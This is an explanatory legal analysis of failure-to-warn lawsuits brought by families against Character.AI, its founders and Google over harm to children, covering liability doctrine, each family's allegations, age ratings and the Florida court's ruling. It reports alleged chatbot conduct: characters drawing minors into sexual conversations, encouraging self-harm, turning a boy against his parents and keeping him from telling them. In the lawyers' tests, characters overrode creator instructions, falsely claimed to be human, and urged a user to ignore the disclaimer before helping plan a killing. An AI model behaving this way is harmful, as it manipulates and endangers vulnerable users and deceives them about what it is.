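# Failure-to-warn claims by families against Character.AI: the Texas suit of December 2024 and the suits that followed

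## What is Character.AI, and what must a family prove to win a failure-to-warn claim?

Character.AI is a chatbot app on which people have open-ended conversations with artificial characters. Character Technologies, Inc., a start-up in Menlo Park, California, launched it in September 2022. In December 2024 two Texas families sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that the app had harmed their children and that nobody had warned them it could. Three more families sued in Colorado and New York in September 2025. The families' failure-to-warn claims rest on the principle in American product law that a product can be unsafe because its maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about. The cases were settled before the company went bankrupt in October 2026, and no court has tested the families' allegations about what happened to their children.

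### How the app worked

In their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), the Texas families take much of their description of the app from the company's help pages. A user picked a character from a menu (a celebrity, a fictional figure, a supposed therapist or tutor) or made a new one. To make one, the user typed a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and, if they wanted, a longer "definition", usually sample dialogue. They could make the character public, share it by link or keep it private. Creators could see how many people had talked to their character but not what it had said.

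The replies came from the company's own large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The creator's description steered the model, but the greeting was the only text in the chat that the creator had written. This matters because Section 230, a US law, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. The families argue that the company supplied the replies itself because its model wrote them. They also allege that the model overrode its users' instructions, so a character might behave sexually even though its creator had told it not to.

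Chats had no set task or natural end. The company added synthetic voices for paying subscribers in November 2023, opened them to all users around March 2024, and introduced two-way voice calls that June. Users gave their own age when they signed up. According to the families, the app's age ratings in the app stores marked it as suitable for children under 13 until about the summer of 2024.

### The founders and Google

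Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built chatbots at Google before founding Character.AI. Shazeer helped develop the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and De Freitas led the team behind Google's early conversational models, Meena and LaMDA. Google reportedly refused to launch Meena on safety and fairness grounds. The two men left in November 2021. In August 2024 they returned to Google, which also hired several of their colleagues and licensed Character.AI's model, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The Texas families, citing a securities filing by Google's parent company, add another $410 million for "intangible assets". Google did not buy Character.AI, and it told NPR's Bobby Allyn, in a story Michigan Public ran as *Lawsuit*, that the two companies were separate.

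This history explains the list of defendants. Character Technologies made the app. The families allege that the founders personally designed and coded much of the model and knew from their years at Google that it was risky. The Texas families also brought a claim against Google for aiding and abetting, meaning that it knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing, and they applied the claim to both the missing warnings and the design. They point to the cloud computing that Google supplied from May 2023. Their boldest allegation is that Google and the founders agreed to develop the technology outside Google to escape its safety rules. They plead this "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet document it. The more modest allegation that the founders knew of the risk is better supported, because if Google had turned down a similar chatbot over safety,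 two people who worked on it there could hardly say later that they had never considered the risk.

### The Florida suit

Megan Garcia sued the same defendants seven weeks before the Texas families did. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, at the age of 14, and she filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) in federal court in Orlando on October 22. In her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), she described herself as the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. The same two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, represented her and the Texas families, and both complaints contain the sentence "The dangerous qualities of C.AI were unknown to everyone but Defendants." That sentence suits a failure-to-warn claim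 because it asserts both that the makers knew of the danger and that users did not. A federal judge let much of the Florida suit go forward in May 2025.

### The four things to prove

A family must prove that the product posed a foreseeable danger, that the maker knew or should have known of it, that the maker gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

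The Texas Supreme Court's decision in *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (Hecht, 1994) shows how these fit together. In 1972 General Motors built a bare truck that buyers could adapt to many uses. Fifteen years later a contractor fitted it with a 2,000-gallon water tank, which, when full, took the truck far over its maximum safe weight. A tyre blew out on the highway, the truck overturned and two workers died. Their families sued. GM knew that overloading was dangerous and accepted that it had to warn all users. It had fixed a metal plate to the doorframe that gave the weight limit and referred to the owner's manual, but the jury found these warnings inadequate, and GM did not contest that finding.

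The families had three of the four elements, but they lost a judgment of more than $4.8 million because they could not show that the flawed warning caused the accident. Nobody at either company that had owned the truck with its tank had checked the plate or the manual for the weight limit. If they had checked and obeyed the limit, the truck would not have been overloaded. The court reasoned that a flaw in a warning cannot have caused an accident if following the warning would have prevented it.

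The last element is usually the hardest to prove. Hecht wrote that whether a driver would have missed the other car by braking is mostly a question of physics, while whether someone would have obeyed a different warning is "more psychology". If the user has died, proving what they would have done "may be virtually impossible".

### Strict liability, negligence and design defect

The Texas families pleaded their warning claim twice, once in strict liability and once in negligence. Strict liability holds a maker responsible for a defective product without proof that it was careless. Negligence holds a company responsible for failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. In *Haslett v. Keirton, Inc*, a 2022 federal ruling under Colorado law, Judge Hegarty explained that strict liability focuses on the product, while negligence focuses on the company's conduct and what it knew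 or should have known.

Negligence and strict liability are closer in warning cases than they sound. Under the Texas rule, as LegalFix summarises it, even a strictly liable maker has to warn only of dangers it knew or reasonably should have known about. In Texas, the remaining difference is mainly over causation. Hecht explains that both kinds of plaintiff must show that the accident would not have happened without the maker's omission, but only a negligence plaintiff must also show that it was foreseeable.

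A design-defect claim, by contrast, alleges that the maker built the product unsafely, regardless of what anyone said about it. In Texas, the plaintiff must prove that a safer alternative design existed, according to CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources*. For a chatbot, that probably means experts would dispute how to train and filter a language model. A family with a warning claim can avoid that dispute and point to a warning that should have appeared on the screen.

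A warning claim can also survive where a design claim fails. Pfotenhauer, in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, describes a New York case in which a worker lost his hand and forearm in a meat grinder. His employer had removed the safety guard, and no label warned against using the machine without it. In New York, a maker can defend a design claim by showing that someone substantially altered the product after sale. The state's highest court held in that case that this defence does not always defeat a failure-to-warn claim. A label costs little, and the maker can anticipate that people remove guards.

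### The heeding presumption

Some states make causation easier to prove with a heeding presumption. Once the plaintiff shows that the warning was missing or inadequate, the court presumes that the user would have followed an adequate one, unless the defendant rebuts that presumption.

Defence lawyers dislike the presumption that a user would have heeded a warning. Bexis (2014), who writes for lawyers defending drug and device makers, traces it to a passage in an influential 1965 summary of American law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The passage allowed a seller who gives a warning to assume that buyers will read and heed it. Courts then reversed its use to help plaintiffs, presuming that buyers would have heeded a warning the seller failed to give. Bexis also separates warnings about how to use a product from warnings about a risk that comes with any use. A person can heed the first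 kind and keep using the product, but heeding the second means giving it up. It is odd to presume that everyone would have done that when millions of people go on smoking.

That objection has some force in Character.AI's case. A notice advising shorter sessions would be a warning about use, but a notice that the app might harm a child's mental health however the child used it would be closer to the label on a cigarette packet.

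### Texas

The Texas Supreme Court adopted the presumption that a plaintiff would have heeded a warning in 1986. It kept the presumption in the truck case, although Justice Hecht conceded that the 1965 passage did not really support it. His reason was that, without it, plaintiffs would have to make self-serving statements about how careful they would have been, and the families of the dead would often have no evidence to offer.

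The presumption is weak, though, because the defendant can rebut it with evidence that the user was, for instance, intoxicated, irresponsible or "lax in judgment". Once rebutted, it disappears, and the plaintiff has to prove causation in the ordinary way. It also does not arise for a plaintiff who ignored instructions that would have prevented the injury. Character.AI displayed a disclaimer saying that characters are not real people, so a Texas court would have had to ask whether heeding it would have kept the children safe.

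A later Texas decision softens the rule. Lexplug's *Chandler v. Gene Messer Ford, Inc* describes a car whose warning referred to "small children", which the owner's manual defined so as to exclude the seven-year-old victim. The court held that people who fail to read an inadequate warning can still rely on the presumption that they would have heeded an adequate one. Texas follows the usual rule on obvious dangers, under which a maker need not warn of what people generally know.

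### Colorado

Colorado courts ask whether a warning tells the ordinary user about the specific risks of any intended or reasonably expected use. Hegarty notes that an open and obvious danger needs no warning unless there is a substantial likelihood that a warning would have prevented the injury. A state statute also presumes that warnings are adequate once a product has been on the market for ten years, but Character.AI was too new for the presumption to apply.

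The heeding presumption has fared badly in Colorado. In *Potthoff v. Alms*, Berman (1978) upheld a trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury on it in a suit by a widow whose husband had died under an earth-moving machine. He wrote that jurors should decide from the evidence what the user would have done, "at least as to an obviously dangerous machine". A chatbot is not an obviously dangerous machine, so a family would have a little room to argue that the ruling does not apply. A federal appeals court said in 1997 that Colorado had such a presumption, but Bexis points out that the remark was not needed to decide the case. A careful lawyer for a Colorado family would have planned to prove causation without the presumption.

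Colorado law is more favorable to families on negligence. In *Palmer v. A.H. Robins Co., Inc* (1984), a case about a contraceptive device that caused severe infections, the Colorado Supreme Court let jurors judge the maker's conduct without expert testimony on what a careful company would have done. They could consider that the company sold the device after minimal testing and without a warning, and kept selling it as signs of danger came in. Under that approach, what a company learns after launch also counts against it.

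### New York

In New York, a maker must warn of dangers from the known and reasonably foreseeable use of its product. The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2016) extended that duty to some dangers that arise when people use the product with another company's. A maker need not warn of obvious dangers, meaning those the user knows or should know about from ordinary observation or common sense, as in the New York Appellate Division's *Lamb v. Kysor Industrial Corp* (2003), where the plaintiff operated a saw for a living. But the obviousness of a danger does not protect the maker from a design claim, according to Lexplug's *Micallef v. Miehle Co*.

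In 2014, Bexis called New York law on the heeding presumption "extremely murky." Several federal judges had applied the presumption, but state appellate courts had repeatedly required plaintiffs to prove that they would have read and heeded a warning. A federal appeals court had described the presumption as only an inference that a jury may draw. According to the National Law Review, the issue came before the state's highest court in the 2016 asbestos case, so the 2014 survey describes the law before that ruling.

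### Whom the maker must warn when the user is a child

None of these cases settles the question for an app that a child can install alone. Garcia alleged a failure to warn "minor customers and parents", and the Texas families alleged a failure to warn "consumers and parents".

The nearest analogy is prescription drugs. *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton v. Michael G. Bullen* (Green, 2012) set out the Texas rule that a drug maker satisfies its duty to the patient by adequately warning the doctor, as an intermediary. A parent could play that role for a young child. But a patient needs a doctor to get the drug, whereas a child could open a Character.AI account without a parent knowing. A warning that appeared only inside the app would have reached the child and perhaps nobody else.

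The choice of audience also changes what a family has to prove about causation. If the warning was for the child, the jury must guess whether a lonely or infatuated 14-year-old would have obeyed it, and in the Florida suit that child could no longer testify. If it was for the parents, the family must show that they would have taken the app away. The parents can testify to that, and the defence can test their testimony against how they handled other apps and screen time. The smoking comparison is also much weaker when the warning is for parents, since they routinely forbid their children things that adults choose for themselves.

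## What did the families say they should have been warned about?

The Texas families sued on December 9, 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas (No. 2:24-cv-01014). The first page of their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, carries the Florida suit's number by mistake, and one of its two warning counts asks for wrongful-death damages although both Texas children are alive. The lawyers seem to have reused much of the Florida complaint. As a result, much of the warning claim could apply to any child who used the app, and only the details about the two families show whether a warning might have helped. Those details come from the parents and have not been tested.

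### J.F. and B.R.

J.F., who is autistic and lives in East Texas, was 17 when his mother, A.F., sued. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), she called herself the second person in the country to bring a product liability suit against an AI company. She and her husband did not allow social media at home, limited J.F.'s screen time, and set Apple's parental controls to block apps rated above 12+. He downloaded Character.AI without their knowledge around April 2023, when he was 15.

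By their account, over the next few months he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks and became violent when they took his phone. They took him to a psychologist and other therapists, but nobody could work out what was wrong. In early November 2023 his mother searched his phone while he slept and found a message urging a sibling to try the app.

The family alleges that characters introduced J.F. to self-harm and talked him out of telling his parents about it. Other characters allegedly turned him against his parents over the screen-time limits and treated killing them as understandable. One allegedly continued a sexual advance after he objected. The lawyers acknowledge that another character told him to call a hotline, but they complain that such advice depended on which character he was talking to, because the app had no standard response to talk of self-harm.

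B.R. was 9 when an older child showed her the app at an after-school group her mother ran. She installed it on her phone, "presumably" under a false age, and used it for almost two years before her mother found out in October 2024. Her mother, who sued when B.R. was 11, alleges that the app exposed B.R. to sexualized conversations throughout that time and that she developed sexualized behavior prematurely. The complaint has eight paragraphs about B.R., which quote none of her chats, and more than sixty about J.F.

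### The dangers the company allegedly knew about

In Count II, the families bring their strict-liability failure-to-warn claim against every defendant, including Google and the two founders. They first argue that the app is a product because it has a definite appearance and place on a phone, every copy is the same, and it is more than an "idea" or "information".

The families then list three dangers that the defendants allegedly knew about. The first is the training data, which they say came from sources widely known to contain toxic conversations and sexual material, including depictions of child sexual abuse. A model trained on such text may produce similar text. The second is that the characters seem human. The lawyers call this the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to attribute a mind and feelings to a chatbot, and they say the company exploited it to hold users' interest and manipulate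 their emotions. The third is that minors are especially susceptible to both of these dangers, because their brains are still developing and they have little experience.

Count VII, the negligence claim, instead lists what could happen to the user: addiction, manipulation, exploitation "and other abuses". A warning about these harms would have been more useful to a parent than a notice that the model had learned from toxic internet text, because most parents could not have worked out from that notice that a character might talk to their child about sex or self-harm.

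To show that the defendants knew of the dangers, the families cite public statements by the defendants, industry executives and experts, and federal regulators. They also allege that users had complained openly of addiction and sexual abuse in app-store reviews and on Reddit and Discord forums that the company moderated. This is decent evidence of knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with the families' claim that only the defendants knew of the dangers. Count VII makes the more defensible claim that "ordinary consumers" would not have realized the risks, since a regulator's blog post can put a company on notice without reaching a parent in Upshur County.

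### The warning they wanted

The families' grievance in Count II is that the company reassured parents when it should have warned them. They allege that it breached its duty mostly by letting minors use the app, advertising it as appropriate for children and listing it in app stores as safe for children under 13.

In Count II, the families say the company should have conspicuously recommended that only adults use the app. They say this was feasible because the company did something close to it in the summer of 2024, when the app's age rating rose to 17+. At the end of the complaint, they ask the court, among other orders, to require the company to tell minors and their parents that the app is unsuitable for minors. They also use the lack of warnings to support their design-defect claim, which lists conspicuous in-app warnings and more prominent disclaimers among the safer alternative designs.

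An adults-only recommendation is simple, and a phone's parental controls can enforce it. But because it doesn't include a reason, a parent who considers a 15-year-old mature for his age might well override it. That parent might leave it in place if the notice mentioned self-harm.

On causation, the families plead that they would have heeded an adequate warning and kept their children off the app, and that they could have sought "additional interventions". This is quite plausible for J.F., because his parents and therapists spent months looking for a cause without knowing the app was on his phone.

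### The 12+ rating

The age rating matters more to J.F.'s claim than any on-screen notice, but his lawyers give inconsistent accounts of its role. In their account of the facts, they say his parents did not know he had the app and never consented to it, but in Count II they say his mother relied on the 12+ rating "in allowing J.F. to download it". A defence lawyer would have questioned her about the inconsistency.

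The claim mostly holds if it means that J.F.'s mother relied on Apple's ratings in general, without looking at Character.AI's. She had set J.F.'s phone to allow only apps rated 12+ or lower, so a 17+ rating would have required him to ask his parents before downloading the app. This would make the argument on causation strong, since it would not depend on J.F.'s own obedience. But the families themselves plead that anyone could reach Character.AI on the web without an account, so he might have used it that way instead.

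The families also write that the 17+ rating "does not and will not" protect users, because the company never checks anyone's age. If so, it is hard to argue that the lack of that rating caused the harm. The families would probably have answered that a higher rating protects children whose parents have switched on parental controls and does little for the rest. J.F.'s parents had switched them on. B.R.'s mother may not have, since B.R. was 9, already too young for an app rated 12+, and the complaint mentions no parental controls on her phone. Her mother needed to be warned by something other than the app's rating.

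Character.AI's own minimum age was 13, or 16 in the European Union, according to the ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*. Apple's store offered the app to 12-year-olds, whom that limit excluded. The Texas families allege that the company misrepresented the app to Apple and others in order to reach children.

The app's rating rose to 17+ in July 2024, according to one passage of the Texas complaint, or in "July or August", according to another. The company changed the app's settings at about the same time. The families allege that it withdrew a "false rating" just before its deal with Google that August. The timing is consistent with their allegation, but the company might also have raised the rating because it had learned how teenagers were using the app. That would be a more innocent reason, though it would still leave open when the company learned this.

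### Texas consumer law, and the request to take the app offline

The families also sued under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which includes a prohibition close to failure to warn. A seller may not withhold information it knew at the time of a transaction in order to induce a consumer to enter a transaction they would otherwise have refused.

This is harder to prove than negligence because the seller must have known the information and withheld it in order to make the deal. The families quote the provision but make little use of it. Their specific allegations under the Act concern misleading statements: characters insisted they were human, and characters without training in psychology or therapy were labelled as psychologists or therapists. The families tie these statements to the sale of subscriptions, but in describing the two children they do not mention either paying for one.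 They ask for triple damages for economic loss and mental anguish, citing the cost of therapy and disrupted schooling as examples of loss.

More than a warning, the families wanted the court to take the app offline until the company showed that it had fixed the defects. The order would cover adults too for as long as the company could not reliably tell who was a minor. They also asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", meaning the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data, including children's chats. Unlike a warning, which a company could add in an afternoon, deletion would have threatened the whole business.

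### Juliana Peralta

The September 2025 suits came from the same law center, this time with the firm McKool Smith. *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors* (Mealey's, 2025) described all three as strict-liability and negligence suits, like the Texas one. News reports mainly quote the new complaints' allegations about the age ratings and what the app failed to do in a crisis, and they do not quote any failure-to-warn count.

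Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Denver on September 15 (No. 1:25-cv-02907, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center). Their daughter Juliana, of Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on November 8, 2023, at age 13. She had used the app for less than three months. Her parents allege that characters drew her into sexual conversations and away from her family and friends. NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) also quotes their allegation that the characters were marketed "as safe for children as young as 12".

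Juliana told one character repeatedly that she wanted to die. Her parents allege that the app did not direct her to help, notify them, alert the authorities or stop chatting. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), based on 300 pages of her chats, gives a more mixed account. The character told her to stop when she spoke of suicide, suggested she confide in people she knew, and advised her to attend an appointment her mother had made with a therapist. She died about a week before the appointment.

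Character.AI confirmed to The Washington Post that it first added a pop-up directing users to a crisis line around October 2024, about two years after launch. It announced the feature the day after Megan Garcia sued. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had shown such messages for years, which would have helped the parents argue that a reasonable company would have done the same.

The missing pop-up and the missing alert look more like design defects than failures to warn. A failure-to-warn claim concerns the dangers of a product, and a message telling a mother that her daughter is suicidal is a warning about the daughter. The parents could still base a warning claim on part of their grievance, which is that nobody told them a child could confide a plan to kill herself to this app and no person would see it. Montoya came close to saying this in CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot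 company after daughter's suicide*, where she compared her daughter's messages to talking to a wall. She wanted the company to bring in a human whenever a user mentioned suicide.

Her parents had devices charge in the hallway overnight, and Montoya occasionally checked the apps on Juliana's phone. She later told CBS News that she had never heard of Character.AI: "I didn't know I needed to look for it." Anthony May, the founder of a legal service called Need An Attorney, told NTD that parents have a duty to supervise devices, and that closer supervision would have been appropriate once Juliana clearly needed outside help. His argument is reasonable up to a point, but parents can only watch for dangers they have some reason to suspect, so the missing warning still matters.

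### T.S. and Nina

The other Colorado suit concerns T.S., a 13-year-old girl. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) places her family in Larimer County, while *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US*, a Denver Post report carried by The Star, places them in Weld County. She needed a smartphone for apps that manage a medical condition. Her parents used Google Family Link, a parental-control service, to block the internet and unapproved apps, and they vetted every app she asked for. In August 2025 they discovered that she had been using Character.AI, where characters allegedly held obscene conversations with her. Her lawyers blame "device and app backdoors". If she got in that way, a stricter app store rating might not have stopped her, and her parents were already careful about what she used.

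Nina's case offers better evidence on causation. She is from Saratoga County, New York, and her lawyers give her age as 15, though The Washington Post reported 14. Her mother knew about the app but, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, thought it was for creative writing and, because of its rating, safe for children as young as 12. In December 2024 her mother read a news story about Sewell Setzer's death, which in effect served as a warning, and blocked the app for good.

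Nina then attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care. She survived and has stopped using the app. This sequence complicates the claim, because the worst injury followed the step that a warning would have recommended. Her mother could reply that an earlier warning would have kept Nina from becoming attached. By December 2024 the mother also needed a warning that an age rating could not provide, about how a dependent child might react to suddenly losing the app.

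### The attack on the Google Play rating

The September suits target Google's store more directly than the Texas suit did. The families allege that the Google Play rating, which presented the app as suitable from age 13, was fraudulent and misled parents. When the families sued, CBS News found the app rated "Teen" on Google Play and 17+ in Apple's store, although The Washington Post gave Apple's rating as 18+.

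Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play. According to Google's help page, a rating describes the maturity of an app's content, not whether the app is designed for users of a particular age. On that view, a "Teen" rating did not mean that a chatbot was good for a teenager's mental health.

This is a fair answer to a claim about emotional dependence but a weaker one to a claim about the sexual conversations, because sexual content is one of the things the ratings are supposed to measure. If characters regularly produced it for 13-year-olds, the rating was wrong by its own standard. The families would still have had to show that Google was responsible for the error. They argued more broadly that Google was "effectively a co-creator" of the app, as Juliana's parents put it, and that Google's own research had long shown that chatbots could dangerously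 mislead people.

The table compares the five children in the Texas and September 2025 suits.

| Child | Main alleged harm | Who lacked the warning | What the family wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.F., 17, Texas | Self-harm, violence toward his parents, sexualized chats | Parents who used Apple's controls but did not know he had the app | An adults-only recommendation; a notice that the app is unsuitable for minors |
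| B.R., 11, Texas | Sexualized chats from the age of 9 | A mother who did not know she had the app | The same |
| Juliana Peralta, 13, Colorado | Sexualized chats, isolation, death by suicide | Parents who had never heard of the app | No "safe at 12" marketing; crisis resources and an alert to her parents |
| T.S., 13, Colorado | Obscene chats, emotional distress | Parents who vetted every app | An honest Google Play rating |
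| Nina, 15, New York | Sexualized chats, dependence, attempted suicide | A mother who knew of the app and trusted its rating | An honest Google Play rating |

### A later suit in Virginia

At least one more family sued before the end of 2025. A nurse in Virginia Beach alleged that characters posing as dead celebrities had drawn her 11-year-old son into sexual conversations, The Independent reported. Mealey's, in *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025), described the case as a negligence and strict-liability suit over a product marketed as safe for minors. This is the same grievance about false reassurance, but the report does not mention a separate failure-to-warn count. Within weeks, the companies agreed to settle the Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York cases, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

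### How the companies replied

In September 2025, a Character.AI spokesperson offered sympathy to Juliana's family and told CBS News that the company invested "tremendous resources" in safety, including self-harm resources and features for minors. The company also said that ConnectSafely, an online-safety organization, reviewed new features before release. Most of this described the app in 2025. Juliana had used it in 2023, before the crisis pop-up existed, and in its statement the company did not address what her parents could have learned about the app then.

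Another spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, told The Washington Post that users create almost all of the app's characters. This is the company's side of the dispute over who supplied the characters' replies. It also bears on the warning claim, because the company could argue that it had less reason to know what the replies would contain if it did not write them.

Google again said the two companies were separate and added that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model or technologies. The statement addressed the allegation that Google had helped build the app, but it did not explain why Google's store still offered the app to teenagers more than a year after Apple's rating had risen to 17+.

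## Could the warning claims have succeeded in court?

Judge Anne Conway's order of May 20, 2025 in the Florida suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, is the best guide to how a court might have treated these claims. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the others go forward, including failure to warn and the claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and had aided and abetted its maker.

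Conway's order did not bind the courts in Texas, Colorado or New York, because one federal trial judge need not follow another and she was applying Florida law. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* noted in June 2025 that Character.AI had also moved to dismiss the Texas suit and that the court had not yet ruled.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability covers only products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway acknowledged that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. Strict-liability claims over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons had failed for that reason. But she also cited a 2022 Florida trial court ruling on a claim that the Lyft app had distracted a driver, who hit the plaintiff. The court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the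 app rather than the ideas in it.

Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app itself, which did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

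In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls that distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. The warning claim illustrates the problem, since a missing notice looks like a defect in the app, but the notice would have to describe what characters might say. Conway allowed the claim without addressing this problem.

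The families could also claim negligence, which requires a duty of care but does not require the app to be a product. Conway found that the defendants owed such a duty because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. A judge who disagreed with her about whether the app was a product could still have let a negligent failure-to-warn claim proceed.

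### Is the output protected speech?

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. They relied on their users' right to receive speech, and Conway agreed that they could assert it on the users' behalf. But she said they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. They had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which involve protected speech, without showing how they were similar.

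Conway drew on a 2024 opinion about social media in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open, so the defendants could have raised the argument again once there was evidence.

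The defendants would have had a good chance of doing better on appeal. Goldman says that strung-together words are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking. He also criticizes Judge Conway for not addressing an Illinois ruling that relied on the First Amendment to reject addiction claims about the game platform Roblox. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* and adds that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

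Even if the characters' output is speech, a warning claim would restrict it less than the Texas families' request to take the app offline, because a company can add a warning without changing what its characters say. The defence could have replied that requiring a warning forces the company itself to speak. US courts accept such requirements more readily when the statement is factual and uncontroversial. A notice that characters may produce sexual content would probably have met that test, but the company could have disputed a notice that the app damages children's mental health.

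### Does Section 230 apply?

Conway's order never mentions Section 230, which protects services only from liability for other people's content. Under that law, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information is a provider of it. The Texas families say in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that Character.AI is such a provider.

The families' lawyers ran tests that support this. They told one character never to tell stories, and it told one as soon as a tester asked. They told another never to swear, and it supplied a list of swear words. In a third chat, a tester posing as a 13-year-old typed 80 words and the model produced 4,135.

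The company's best argument was that users create nearly all the characters and steer every conversation. That might protect it from a claim about a character's name or greeting, which a user wrote. The argument is weak for the chatbot's replies, because the company built and ran the model that generated them. The company would also have found it awkward to argue both that the replies were its own protected expression and that somebody else had supplied them. Goldman observes that relying on listeners' rights let the defendants avoid taking a position on whether they were publishing the content.

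The families could also argue that their failure-to-warn claims concerned the company's own silence about a danger it knew of. Section 230 looks like the weakest of the defences here.

### Was there already a warning?

Character.AI could point to its disclaimer. The older version, in small type, read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" By November 3, 2024, twelve days after Garcia sued, the company had replaced it. The new version described the character as "an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", told users to "treat everything it says as fiction" and added that what it said "should not be relied upon as fact or advice". According to *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the company changed the text from orange to white but did not change its size or position.

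Of the five children in the Texas and September 2025 suits, only Nina and T.S. are likely to have seen the longer version. Because it was a later safety measure, federal evidence rules would have barred the other families from using it to prove that the first version was inadequate. They could have used it to show that a better warning was feasible, if the defendant disputed that.

The Texas families' lawyers also tested whether characters would contradict the disclaimer:

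- A character playing an attorney insisted that it was a real person who used ChatGPT to automate its replies.
- A character playing a serial killer told a tester posing as a high-school student to ignore the disclaimer, and then helped him plan a killing.
- Another character said that its own chat showed no such notice and suggested that the company might be testing something new.

The lawyers chose these characters and wrote the questions, so the tests show what the app could do, not what J.F. or B.R. saw. The tests would still have hurt the defence at trial, because a jury would have struggled to call a warning adequate when the product told users to disregard it.

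The disclaimer would have covered only part of the danger, even if no character had contradicted it. In the Texas truck case, the question was whether obeying the existing warning would have prevented the accident. A child who obeyed Character.AI's disclaimer and treated every word as fiction could still have read sexual material or become dependent, as people do on games they know are invented. The defence had a better argument on self-harm, at least under the newer wording, because a child who never took a character's words as advice might not have acted on them.

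The founders' own research weakened the disclaimer as a defence to the claims about dependence. Shazeer and De Freitas co-wrote a Google paper on LaMDA, which the Texas complaint quotes. The paper said that people extend social expectations to human-like chatbots "even when explicitly aware that they are not human".

### Would a warning have changed anything?

In the Florida suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read the warnings that come with software. Judge Conway replied that she knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. She found it enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app, and could have sought other help, if she had known of the dangers.

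The Texas families pleaded almost the same thing, so they would probably have passed that test before a judge who shared Conway's view. At trial they would have needed evidence. Conway also noted that causation fails in Florida if the plaintiff did not read a warning that was there or already knew of the risk.

Nina's mother, who had trusted the app's age rating, had the most direct evidence that she would have heeded a warning, because she blocked the app after reading about Sewell's death. But Nina's suicide attempt came after the block, so the defence could have argued that her mother already knew of the risk by then. Her case was stronger for the harm that came before the block, such as the sexualized chats.

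A warning inside the app may not reach a parent who does not know the child uses it. Goldman asks whether Garcia ever used the service in a way that would have shown her the warning she wanted. The same question applies to the parents of J.F., B.R. and Juliana, who would have had to argue for a warning outside the app, such as one in the app store or a message asking a parent to approve the account.

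J.F.'s family could avoid much of this difficulty by relying on the Apple parental controls his parents used. The other families could argue that a public warning would have reached the professionals around the child. Sewell's therapist did not know that he used Character.AI and blamed social media for his problems. A therapist who had heard of the danger might have asked about chatbots. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the therapist asking, the child answering truthfully and the parents acting in time.

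The hardest case is a child already in distress. By Garcia's account, Sewell became addicted within a couple of months. His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024, because of his mental health and behavior, but he found it five days later and used the app shortly before he died. J.F. told his parents that he would return to Character.AI at the first opportunity. A warning to the child or the parents at that point might have come too late. The families' best argument was therefore about the first weeks of use, before the child had much to lose by stopping.

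### Suicide as an intervening cause

The families of children who died faced another obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause that ends the defendant's responsibility, with exceptions that vary by state. An intervening cause is an event between the defendant's wrong and the injury.

Conway treated liability for suicide as a question of duty. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty. Having custody of the person, as a hospital does, can create that duty. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character.AI had physical custody of Sewell, but Conway found a duty on the broader ground that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk. A jury would still have had to decide whether the missing warning caused his death.

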